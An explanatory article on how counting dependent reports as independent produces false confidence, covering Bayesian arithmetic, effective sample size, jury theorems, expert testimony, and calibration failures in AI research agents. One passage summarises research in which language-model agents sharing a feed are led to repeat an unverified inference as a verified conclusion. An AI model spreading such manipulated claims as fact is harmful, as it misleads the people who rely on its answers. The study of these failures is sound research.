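# Hidden source correlation and false confidence in AI systems that aggregate evidence

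## What does it mean to count the same evidence twice?

Double counting is the error of weighing reports that depend on one another as if they were independent. It makes a person or program more confident than the evidence allows. Statisticians and sensor engineers studied this error decades before language models existed. It now matters for AI systems too, because they condense many documents into one answer.

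Suppose three newspapers report that a factory will close. A reader who finds all three articles will probably feel surer than a reader who finds one. But if all three papers rewrote the same news agency story, and the agency's reporter had spoken to one official, the second and third articles would read the same whether the official was right or wrong. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) point out in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that journalists treat such reprints as one source. Such copying is common enough to matter. Their software linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy in another outlet.

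### Reports, origins and shared errors

A *report* is any item that bears on a question, such as a document, a sensor reading, a model's answer or an agent's summary. Its *origin* is the first observation, dataset or testimony behind it, and its *lineage* is the chain of copying, summarising or citing that leads from the origin to the report. The factory case has three reports and one origin, the official's statement, and all three lineages run through the agency. An *aggregator*, such as an editor, a formula or an AI system, combines the reports into one judgement.

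In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) contrasts two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, the first analyst examined the firm's audited accounts, the second had payment data from its banks, and the third interviewed its suppliers. The analysts in the other group give different, detailed arguments, but all relied on the same credit-rating report. Counting votes or distinct arguments cannot tell the two groups apart.

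Reports that share an origin may still differ in what they add. A *copy* repeats or paraphrases another report and contains no new observation. A *re-reading* is a fresh but fallible extraction from an origin already used, as when a second accountant goes through the same set of accounts. The second accountant may catch the first one's mistake, but no number of accountants can make up for accounts that are themselves false. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, make the same distinction: verbatim copies add nothing, while each further noisy report from a shared source adds something, but less than the one before. Statisticians express the total as an effective number of reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry the same information.

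*Corroboration* is agreement between reports whose errors do not share a cause. Separate origins do not guarantee this. Two surveys may question entirely different people and both be wrong because they sampled the same unrepresentative population. Two sensors may take separate measurements under the same interference. Bara uses such cases to show that a complete record of where reports came from would still not prove their independence. Shared origins and shared errors are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

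Corroboration requires *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing that one report is wrong gives an observer no information about whether another is wrong. The definition fixes the true answer because reports can agree simply by being accurate. Two working thermometers in a warm room agree because the room is warm, and this is no reason to doubt them. *Jury theorems*, a chapter on majority voting, gives a subtler example. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty, so their successes will correlate even if no juror has influenced another. Fixing the true answer removes this harmless correlation and leaves the kind that is a problem for an aggregator.

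Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, offer a way to test whether votes are re-readings of one body of evidence. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and then learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". If the votes were conditionally independent given the defendant's guilt, those ten mistakes would not help the observer predict the eleventh vote. But because the jurors all saw the same trial, ten mistakes in a row suggest that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably err too. A larger jury averages out individual misreadings, but it does not correct for misleading evidence, such as a stray hair that the wind blew to the crime scene.

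### Three reports, each right 70% of the time

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much confidence the mistake creates. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule then takes one line:

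new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person who hasn't read any reports thinks the factory is as likely to close as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that each newspaper report is right 70% of the time, whether or not the factory will close. A report that the factory will close then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, so after one such report the odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%.

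A second agreeing report that is conditionally independent of the first has the same likelihood ratio and raises the odds to 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%. A third raises them to 343 to 27, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%.

With copies the sum comes out differently, because the likelihood ratio of the second report has to take account of what the first one already contained. Once the agency story states that the factory will close, a faithful rewrite will state it too, with certainty, whether or not it is true. The ratio is 1 divided by 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the odds at 7 to 3, and the third article leaves them there again. The right answer is still 70%. An aggregator that answers 93% has 23 points of false confidence, all of it from entering 7/3 twice where the correct figure was 1. The gap widens with every further copy:

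| Agreeing reports | Probability if independent | Probability if all are copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70% |

Most real collections of reports fall somewhere between the two columns. Three re-readings of one document, or three reports with separate origins and partly shared errors, would normally justify more than 70% but less than 93% confidence. The reports can look identical in every case. Bara works through a two-report version of this example, in which the same pair of agreeing reports warrants 70% or 84.5% confidence, depending on the reports' history.

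### Overconfidence is not the same as error

A conclusion based on double-counted evidence may well be true. In the copied case, the factory does close seven times out of ten, and an aggregator that answers 93% favours the same outcome as one that answers 70%. The inflated number causes harm when someone acts on it. An investor who sells only if the probability of closure is at least 90% would sell at 93%, when the correct figure of 70% would have led them to wait.

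When reports conflict, double counting can also change the answer. Suppose three copies of one report state that the factory will close, while two independent reports state that it will stay open. Each report is again right 70% of the time. Counting every copy separately gives three reports against two and odds of 7 to 3 in favour of closure, but counting the copies as one report gives one against two and odds of 7 to 3 in favour of staying open.

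Any single confident claim may turn out true or false, so an observer can detect overconfidence only over many cases. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true. If an aggregator stated 93% confidence in one claim from each of a thousand sets of three copied reports, about 700 of the claims would prove true, rather than the expected 930. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical gap. Across several sets of questions, models stated 88% confidence on average in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

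The gap can be much larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chances of resolving mathematical conjectures and then had it attempt 87 of them. The mean stated chance was 0.617, and the success rate was 0.103. The model still tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve, so its estimates were useful for ranking problems even though they were too high on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

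For numerical estimates, the corresponding measure is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the truth falls inside a stated interval. Intervals labelled 95% should contain the truth 95 times in 100; if they contain it less often, they are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), language models' 95% intervals contained the truth in only 9% to 44% of cases. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked for intervals at levels from 90% to 99.8% and found that actual coverage hardly changed as the requested level rose. Recent models have the same problem. Every model in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning from data, fell short of 95%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 46%, though the number of tasks was small.

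These tests show that overconfidence is common but don't establish its cause, because they concern models that answer questions, not models that merge copied reports. To isolate double counting, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change only the number of reports. Bara did this with a small language model and short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. The model read one memo up to 32 times, and a formula combined its estimates as if they were independent. Across 300 such cases, coverage of the 95% interval fell from 0.940 with one reading to 0.263 with 32. The average of 32 readings was only a little closer to the truth than a single reading, but the formula narrowed the interval as if the readings came from 32 separate memos. When the same formula received 16 readings of 16 separate memos, coverage was 0.927, so adding reports did little harm when each had its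 own source.

### How AI systems combine reports

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers using the information in its prompt and the information stored during training in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search step first fetches the passages most similar to the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

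A research agent chooses its own searches. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce such an agent to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent writes its findings from the pool of evidence it has fetched. A team of agents divides this work. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a team in which an orchestrator plans the tasks, several readers extract passages in parallel, an aggregator merges the passages for each task into a short summary, and a writer produces the full report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial product with a similar design, in which a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once. At the end of the process, a panel of model judges, made up of several models or several runs of one model,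 assesses the same claim or answer and reaches a verdict by voting or averaging.

Some of these systems combine reports by an explicit formula, such as a majority vote. In many others, a model reads everything in its prompt and writes a conclusion. That procedure contains no likelihood ratios, so nobody can look up whether the model counted the third article as 7/3 or as 1.

Dependence enters at three places: the material a system collects, the reader that interprets it, and the messages that come back to the system as new input.

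The material may contain copies before any model processes it, as in the factory case. A system can also add duplicates. Anthropic found that early subagents with vague instructions ran identical searches; in one case, two of them both investigated current supply chains. The aggregator in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* guards against some of this duplication by keeping an identifier for each source and merging overlapping evidence from the same source. That should catch a page that two readers fetched, but it will not connect two newspapers' rewrites of the same agency story, because they are different pages.

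Even when documents have separate origins, the model that reads them can introduce dependence. A model that misunderstands a certain kind of table may misunderstand it in every document that contains one, and several agents that run on the same model may all repeat the mistake. Bara estimated a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors that one model made in repeated readings of the same memo. That figure is for one small model and one type of document, and it does not show how far errors carry over from one document to another. A model asked only to paraphrase a report may also correct or supplement the text with what it learned in training, which adds an origin that no list of citations records.

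Double counting is hardest to detect from inside the system when a model's own output returns to it. As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, "A report is not always a new observation". A model states a claim, a user quotes it in a summary, and the summary later reaches the model in a new prompt, where it looks like outside support. Researchers in distributed estimation call this inadvertent reuse "data incest". Confidence can reinforce the loop, since people may pass on a confident answer more often than a hesitant one.

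*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how an inference that one agent added can circulate through summaries until other agents repeat it as a verified conclusion. In the paper's experiment, the agents drew on one shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

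## How much is another report from the same origin worth?

A second reader of the same document can help a good deal if most of the error comes from the reading, but can do little if most of it is in the document itself. Bara quantifies this with a short statistical model for AI agents.

### Averaging removes the readers' errors but not the document's

Suppose several analysts read one memo to estimate a company's quarterly revenue. The memo is the origin, and its figure may be wrong:

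origin = truth + origin error

Each analyst works out the revenue from the memo and may slip in doing so:

report = truth + origin error + reading error

Assume that both kinds of error average out to zero over many cases. Let s² be the variance of the origin error and v² the variance of the reading error, where variance is the average squared error. Assume also that the analysts' reading errors are independent of one another and of the memo's error. A single report then has an error variance of s² + v².

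Now take the average of m reports. The same origin error is in every report, so it passes into the average unchanged. The reading errors differ from report to report and partly cancel, which shrinks their variance to v²/m. The average therefore has an error variance of

s² + v²/m

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so m reports together have a precision of 1/(s² + v²/m). As m grows, v²/m shrinks towards zero and the precision rises towards a limit of 1/s². With enough analysts, the average gets arbitrarily close to what the memo implies, but it still contains the memo's own error.

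Suppose the memo has a typical error of £3 million and each analyst's reading adds a typical error of £4 million, where "typical error" means one standard deviation. Then s² is 9, v² is 16, and a single report has a variance of 25, so its typical error is √25, or £5 million. The table compares three ways of obtaining more reports. A copy of an analyst's report repeats both errors, so it changes nothing. A re-reading of the same memo has a new reading error but the same origin error. A report on a separate memo has a new error of each kind.

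| Reports | Copies of one report | Re-readings of one memo | One reading each of separate memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.0m | £5.0m | £5.0m |
| 2 | £5.0m | £4.1m | £3.5m |
| 4 | £5.0m | £3.6m | £2.5m |
| 16 | £5.0m | £3.2m | £1.25m |
| Unlimited | £5.0m | £3.0m | approaches zero |

An aggregator that mistook 16 readings of one memo for reports on 16 different memos would give a typical error of £1.25 million when the real figure was £3.2 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), its 95% intervals would contain the truth only about 56% of the time. Bara ran a similar calculation on 60,000 simulated cases for each combination of reports and origins, with the two kinds of error equally large. With 32 reports from one origin, 95% intervals from a formula that assumed independence contained the truth 38% of the time, compared with 95% for a formula that allowed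 for the shared origin.

The model also shows that reading more memos reduces error more than rereading the same one. Sixteen readings spread evenly over four memos would have a typical error of £1.8 million, compared with £3.2 million for 16 readings of one memo.

### The effective number of reports

The same result has a more convenient form. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two reports. In this model r is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the origin:

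r = s² / (s² + v²)

For the memo, r is 9/25, or 0.36. A little algebra then turns the precision of m reports into the precision of one report multiplied by

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This is the effective number of reports. Sixteen readings of the memo have an effective number of 2.5. The first reading counts as one report, the second adds 0.47, the third adds 0.27, and the sixteenth adds less than 0.02.

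| Reports (m) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1 |

For any positive r, the effective number of reports cannot exceed 1/r. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are worth only about nine independent ones.

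The formula comes from survey sampling. Bara credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 *design effect* is its denominator. A survey of ten people on each of a hundred streets will usually give less precise averages than a survey of a thousand people chosen separately, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler worked out the equivalent for experts. According to Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated how much uncertainty remains after a decision maker consults a group of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. They called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low".

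Robin Hogarth had reached an essentially equivalent formula in 1978 while asking how many experts to consult. The formula implies, as Broomell and Budescu stress, that adding someone less accurate who makes different mistakes may improve a panel's average more than adding the most accurate person available.

Human experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60, and studies of economic modelling with correlations from 0.82 to 0.96. Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the 13 forecasters the equivalent of 1.6 independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because 0.60 is the correlation between their forecasts, which rise and fall together partly because they follow the same real sales. The formula should use the correlation between their errors,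 which can be calculated only once the true values are known.

The formula is exact for the precision of a plain average when all reports are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. It measures all the information the reports contain about the truth only if the errors also follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it is an approximation. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that the equivalent number of independent experts can be calculated exactly in some cases, but only bounded above and below in others. Real reading errors can also be extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. In Bara's experiment with a language model, 1.2% of reading errors exceeded three standard deviations, compared with an expected 0.27%.

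In practice, a wrong value of r may matter more than the shape of the error distribution. Ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones if r is 0.1, but only 2.7 if r is 0.3. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* developed an early model of this kind and found its combined result "quite sensitive" to the dependence between sources. Sensor engineers have more cautious rules for cases where the correlation is unknown.

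### When one model does all the reading

So far the analysts have made their reading mistakes independently. That is hard to believe when the "analysts" are 16 runs of one language model, since all of them may stumble over the same sentence. Let g be the correlation between their reading errors. The error variance of the average then becomes

s² + g·v² + (1 − g)·v²/m

Only the last term shrinks as reports accumulate. The ceiling on precision falls from 1/s² to 1/(s² + g·v²) because the shared part of the reading error acts like a second origin error. If g is 0.5 in the memo example, an unlimited number of runs would have a typical error of £4.1 million, the same as two independent analysts.

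In Bara's experiment, the memo errors and reading errors gave an r of 0.33. If the reading errors had been independent, repeated readings could therefore have been worth up to three reports. But the reading errors had a measured correlation of 0.72, which raises the overall correlation between reports to 0.81 and lowers the limit to 1.23 reports.

The observed errors matched the lower figure. The variance of the average fell from 9,177 with one reading to 7,510 with 32, whereas independent reading errors would have brought it down to about 2,680. An accurate margin of error therefore had to account for the shared reading errors as well as the shared memo. A formula that allowed only for the memo produced 95% intervals that contained the true value as little as 85.0% of the time. Allowing for both raised this to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the second correction only after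 the first proved inadequate, but estimated the correlation on a separate set of 100 cases.

Shared reading errors can also limit the value of separate origins. Suppose each analyst reads a different memo, but any two analysts' reading errors still have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all misunderstand the same accounting term. The memos' own errors average out, but half of the reading variance remains, so the typical error cannot fall below £2.8 million, however many memos they read.

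Whether this happens depends on the task. In Bara's experiment, mistakes hardly carried over from memo to memo. With 16 separate memos, the typical error was 23.5, close to the 22 or so expected if the mistakes were fully independent. But for rough numerical estimates made without documents, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that errors common to all of a model's answers to a question made up about 87% of the squared error.

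### A limit on every kind of processing

The ceiling is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, so it doesn't depend on normal errors or on averaging. If reports derive from one origin and nothing else, together they contain no more information about the truth than the origin does. This holds for any number of summaries, translations, critiques, debates or votes. A related theorem by the statistician David Blackwell shows that a person who has the origin, and can make full use of it, will make decisions at least as good on average as those of a person who has only the reports.

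A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. In Bara's simulation, the origin contained 0.5 bits of information about the true value. Sixteen readings of that origin together contained 0.48 bits, nearly all of it. Sixteen readings, each from a separate origin, together contained 1.6 bits.

Reports after the first can still add information under the theorem. One summary of a long audit may cover the company's cash and another its debts, so a reader learns more from both than from either alone. Together, the summaries still contain no more information than the audit. This limit applies only if they are drawn from the audit "and from nothing else". A summarizer who corrects the audit from outside knowledge, as a language model may, adds a second origin.

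### Yes-or-no reports

Many reports answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a factory will close, rather than give a numerical estimate. Shao and colleagues worked out exact values for this case. In their model, a source holds a yes or a no, which may be wrong. Each report passes on the source's answer but sometimes flips it by mistake, independently of the other reports. The researchers kept each report 65% reliable and varied only the dependence, meaning the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another from the same source is.

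At a dependence of 0, the source is always right, and mistakes occur only when a report flips the source's answer. At 1, the reports copy the source perfectly, so every mistake comes from the source. Between 0 and 1, both kinds of mistake occur. At 0.3, for instance, the source is right about 75% of the time and each report flips its answer about 20% of the time.

The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. We measure a report's worth by its effect on the log odds, because the effects of independent reports add up on that scale. The last column applies the result to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

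| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total worth of three | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

The formula for numerical estimates gives 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows, so it slightly overstates what yes-or-no reports are worth. Their value also levels off sooner. At a dependence of 0.3, an unlimited number of agreeing reports would be worth 1.77, and the first three already provide 1.70. Once three readers agree on what the source holds, a fourth adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the source is right.

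Suppose instead that two of the three reports answer yes and one answers no. At any dependence below 1, the three together are worth exactly one yes report, because the no cancels one yes, just as it would if all three were independent. Dependence reduces only the extra weight of unanimity. Going from a 2–1 split to 3–0 agreement triples the weight of the evidence when the reports are independent, but adds only about a quarter at a dependence of 0.6.

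### Juries that share their evidence

The classic case for trusting large numbers of yes-or-no reports is a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each juror has the same better-than-even chance of voting correctly, and the votes are conditionally independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

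Dietrich and List kept the assumption that jurors are competent, but because all jurors see the same trial, they assumed that votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. They also assumed that each juror has a better-than-even chance of voting as an ideal observer would. This observer interprets any evidence as well as anyone could, but still gets the verdict wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, its majority therefore becomes increasingly certain to match the ideal observer, and its chance of being correct converges on the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

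Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror then reaches the right verdict 74% of the time, either by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence. The majority of an 11-person jury is right 89% of the time, and no jury of any size exceeds 90%. If jurors with the same 74% accuracy were independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, the majority of 11 would be right 96% of the time, and accuracy would approach 100% as the jury grew.

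The difference matters most for proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Suppose a court convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds 95%, and that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial. If the jurors were independent, three unanimous votes for guilt would raise the probability to 95.8%, which is enough to convict. With shared evidence, the probability can never pass 90%. Dietrich and List remark that even a unanimous jury of ten million would then fall short. The jurors can be nearly certain about what the evidence suggests, but the evidence is too weak to meet the 95% threshold.

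They also found that unanimity loses its special significance in very large juries. If each juror interprets the evidence correctly 80% of the time, an 80% vote for guilt in a huge jury supports the same probability of guilt as a unanimous one. Either result establishes how an ideal observer would interpret the evidence, and the votes provide no information beyond that.

Not all dependence has this effect. In earlier models, some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to a common school of thought. A jury in those models still approaches certainty as it grows, but more slowly, provided the correlation is not too high. This is because each vote still has its own connection to the facts of the case, which is lost when all the jurors rely on the same fixed body of evidence.

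Dietrich and List's result also assumes that jurors do better than chance with every possible body of evidence. If most people misread a certain kind of forensic test, they share a reading error, and adding jurors makes the majority more likely to depart from the ideal observer's verdict. Condorcet's theorem still applies where its conditions hold. If each juror had watched the crime from a different window, a larger jury would bring more evidence as well as more votes.

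### When correlation makes a second report more valuable

Positive correlation reduces the value of a second report when both reports are equally accurate. A known correlation can instead raise the second report's value if the correlation is negative or one report is much less accurate than the other.

Negatively correlated errors tend to cancel when reports are averaged. A balance with arms of slightly unequal length overstates a weight placed in one pan and understates it in the other, so the average of the two weighings is almost exactly right. In the effective-number formula, a correlation of −0.5 makes two reports worth four independent ones.

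A second report can even be useless alone but decisive when combined with the first. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 540 grams with a parcel on it and 40 grams with nothing on it. The empty reading would be the same whatever the parcel weighed, so by itself it gives no information about the parcel. But subtracting it from the first reading gives the parcel's weight, 500 grams, because both readings contain the same error. Bara's definition of a report's contribution allows for such cases because it measures what a report adds to the reports already in hand, rather than what it reveals by itself.

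The same thing can happen when both reports are informative but one is worse. Suppose two thermometers are in the sun, and the second heats up twice as much as the first. If the air is at 20 degrees and the first reads 22, the second will read 24. Someone who knows the ratio can double the first reading, subtract the second, and get 20. Averaging the two readings gives 23, which is less accurate than the first reading alone.

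In less perfect cases the value of the second report first falls and then rises as the correlation increases. Clemen and Winkler (1986) give the standard formula for the best weights when forecast errors are normally distributed. If the first report has an error variance of 1, the second has an error variance of 4, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best combination has a variance of 0.80. At a correlation of 0.5 the second report is worthless, because its best weight is zero and the variance stays at 1. At 0.8 the variance is back to 0.80, and at 0.9 it is 0.54, so the second report is worth far more than an independent report of the same quality. Its weight is then negative, about −0.57. As with the thermometers, the gap between the two reports shows which way the first one has probably erred.

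An aggregator gets this benefit only if it has accurate values for the correlation and the size of each error. If its weights are set for a correlation of 0.9 but the true correlation is 0.5, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.98, about twice that of the first report alone.

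## Do people discount dependent reports, and should they always?

Philosophers have approached this question through expert testimony. A layperson who cannot follow a technical argument can still count how many experts accept it. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) examines when that count is informative. Its central example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers, however many there are. Checking each follower's track record would not reveal the problem, because followers who share all the guru's opinions are exactly as reliable as the guru.

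### The guru's followers

Goldman's argument uses the likelihood ratio. Once a listener knows that the guru believes a claim, the ratio for a follower's agreement is

P(follower agrees, given that the guru believes the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees, given that the guru believes the claim and it is false)

For a blind follower, this ratio is 1 / 1, as it was for the newspapers that rewrote an agency story. A follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru can be just as uninformative. If a follower accepts 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

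Barnett gives a similar case in *Belief Dependence*. A student in a logic exam rolls a die and copies a classmate's answer unless the die lands on six, in which case the student writes the opposite. If the classmate is good at logic, the student will be right more often than not. But anyone who has already seen the classmate's answer learns from the student's answer only whether the die landed on six.

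A follower's agreement adds evidence if it is more likely when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman says this can happen when the follower has separate access to the facts, as a second eyewitness does, or listens to the guru's reasons and looks for flaws the guru overlooked. Goldman therefore accepts that people who rely partly on the same source can strengthen the case for a claim, but objects to assuming that they do.

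The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should presume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that this is a poor starting point, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties.

### A newspaper that checks before it prints

The factory example shows how much a check can help. Suppose the agency's story has a 70% chance of being true, and a newspaper telephones the factory's suppliers before reprinting it. Assume the newspaper prints every true story and catches half of the false ones, the same catch rate as a student who double-checks copied answers in one of Barnett's examples.

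The newspaper then always prints the story if it is true and prints it half the time if it is false. Its decision to print therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds that the story is true from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 82.4%. A second independent report would give a similar probability, 84.5%.

| False stories caught | Likelihood ratio of the reprint | Probability of closure |
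|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 75.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 82.4% |
| 57% | 2.33 | 84.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 95.9% |

A newspaper that checks a claim very well can add more evidence than a second independent report would, because the suppliers are another source of information.

A reprint adds support only if the newspaper rejects false stories more often than true ones. If the newspaper also rejects one true story in five, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and the probability of closure falls to 78.9%. If it rejects half of all stories, whether true or false, its reprint adds no support, even though the newspaper looks selective.

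Checks can also depend on one another. If a second newspaper checks the story equally well and its mistakes are independent of the first newspaper's, the probability rises to 90.3%. But if both editors call the same supplier and would both believe the same wrong answer, the second reprint leaves the probability at 82.4%.

### Vouching for the source

A person who can't check a claim may still be a good judge of who is likely to get it right. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, uses this possibility to reject Goldman's general principle, arguing that the formal proof rests on "an illegitimate assumption". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, identify this as the assumption that the listener's probabilities stay fixed when another person defers to the expert. In Coady's example, people who repeat a weather forecast may know no meteorology, but if they have seen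 the forecaster's past predictions come true, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

For example, suppose half of all news agencies are good and get 90% of their stories right, and the other half are poor and get 50% right. A story from an unknown agency is then right 70% of the time, as before. A newspaper editor who knows the trade subscribes to 80% of the good agencies but only 20% of the poor ones, and prints whatever they send without checking it.

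When this newspaper carries the story about the factory, the chance that the agency is good rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the story is true rises to 82%, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The reprint is therefore evidence for the story, even though the editor would have printed that agency's story whether it was true or false.

Goldman's ratio gives the same answer if the reader's uncertainty about the agency is included in the calculation. Good agencies supply a larger share of the true stories, so a true story is more likely to reach this newspaper than a false one, and the ratio is about 1.95. It would be 1 for a reader who already knew how good the agency was.

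If a second editor with the same skill independently chose the same agency, the probability would rise to about 88%. No number of such editors could raise it above 90%, because even a good agency is right only 90% of the time.

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion to Coady's in a 2013 paper that Barnett examines in detail. Lackey distinguishes people who assess a source and watch for reasons to doubt it from people who merely parrot it. Lackey argues that agreement from the first group adds support even if their belief rests entirely on the source. Parroting adds no support, but Lackey attributes this to the parroters' irrationality and sees no need for a principle about dependence to explain it.

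Barnett replies with a deliberately unrealistic case in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else. One person judges a chick's sex by its head movements, and millions of others judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and no one ever misapplies either. If the lone observer answers "female" and the millions answer "male", an onlooker should give each answer a probability of 50%. The millions all use the same method and are all wrong whenever it fails, so their answers count as one report, even if they have never met.

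Under Barnett's own test, a second person's opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the first person's opinion could have predicted it with certainty. This test can accommodate much of what Coady and Lackey say about vetting. A student's decision to copy a classmate's answer is informative if the observer doesn't know how the student will rate the classmate, because it reveals a favourable rating. If the observer already knows the rating, the copied answer adds nothing, and the observer would have just as much reason to trust the classmate if the student had missed the exam.

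The same applies to the editor. An editor's decision to subscribe to an agency is evidence about the agency, but a reader who has already counted it should not count it again each time the newspaper prints another of the agency's stories.

### Discussion and rumour

Experts also influence one another by argument. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes accepting a colleague's conclusion on trust from examining the colleague's reasons and finding them convincing. Both make the experts' opinions statistically dependent, but only the first involves giving up one's own judgement. Two experts who talk may rule out alternatives that neither could have excluded alone, and their agreement can then be more reliable than if they had worked apart.

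Wright also finds a gap in a formal proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence. Dellsén assumes that the two groups he compares are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so all its extra agreement must be on false claims. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on false claims, the more dependent group's agreement would be better evidence. How a group's members influence one another therefore determines whether dependence makes the group less reliable.

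Coady extends the defence of dependent testimony to rumours. Each person who hears a rumour decides whether to pass it on, so a community may filter out implausible rumours, and one that has spread widely has survived many such decisions. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, objects that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. In medieval Europe, false stories that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes spread easily among people already hostile to Jews. Thousands of repetitions added no support because the listeners all judged the stories with the same prejudice.

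Alexandra does accept the argument for some settings. Research since the 1940s has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. Employees often have a stake in whether a rumour is true, some have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. These conditions resemble those of the newspaper that checks before it prints.

### What people do in experiments

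In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann ruled out checking or vetting. Participants earned money for accurately estimating an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise estimate of it. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each of that estimate and one of the others.

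Suppose the first computer's estimate was 200 and the other three were 100. The best answer is their average, 125. A participant in the second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150. Since participants knew how the messages were produced, they could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the message and subtracting 200. Someone who averaged the four messages would answer 162.5, giving the first computer's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

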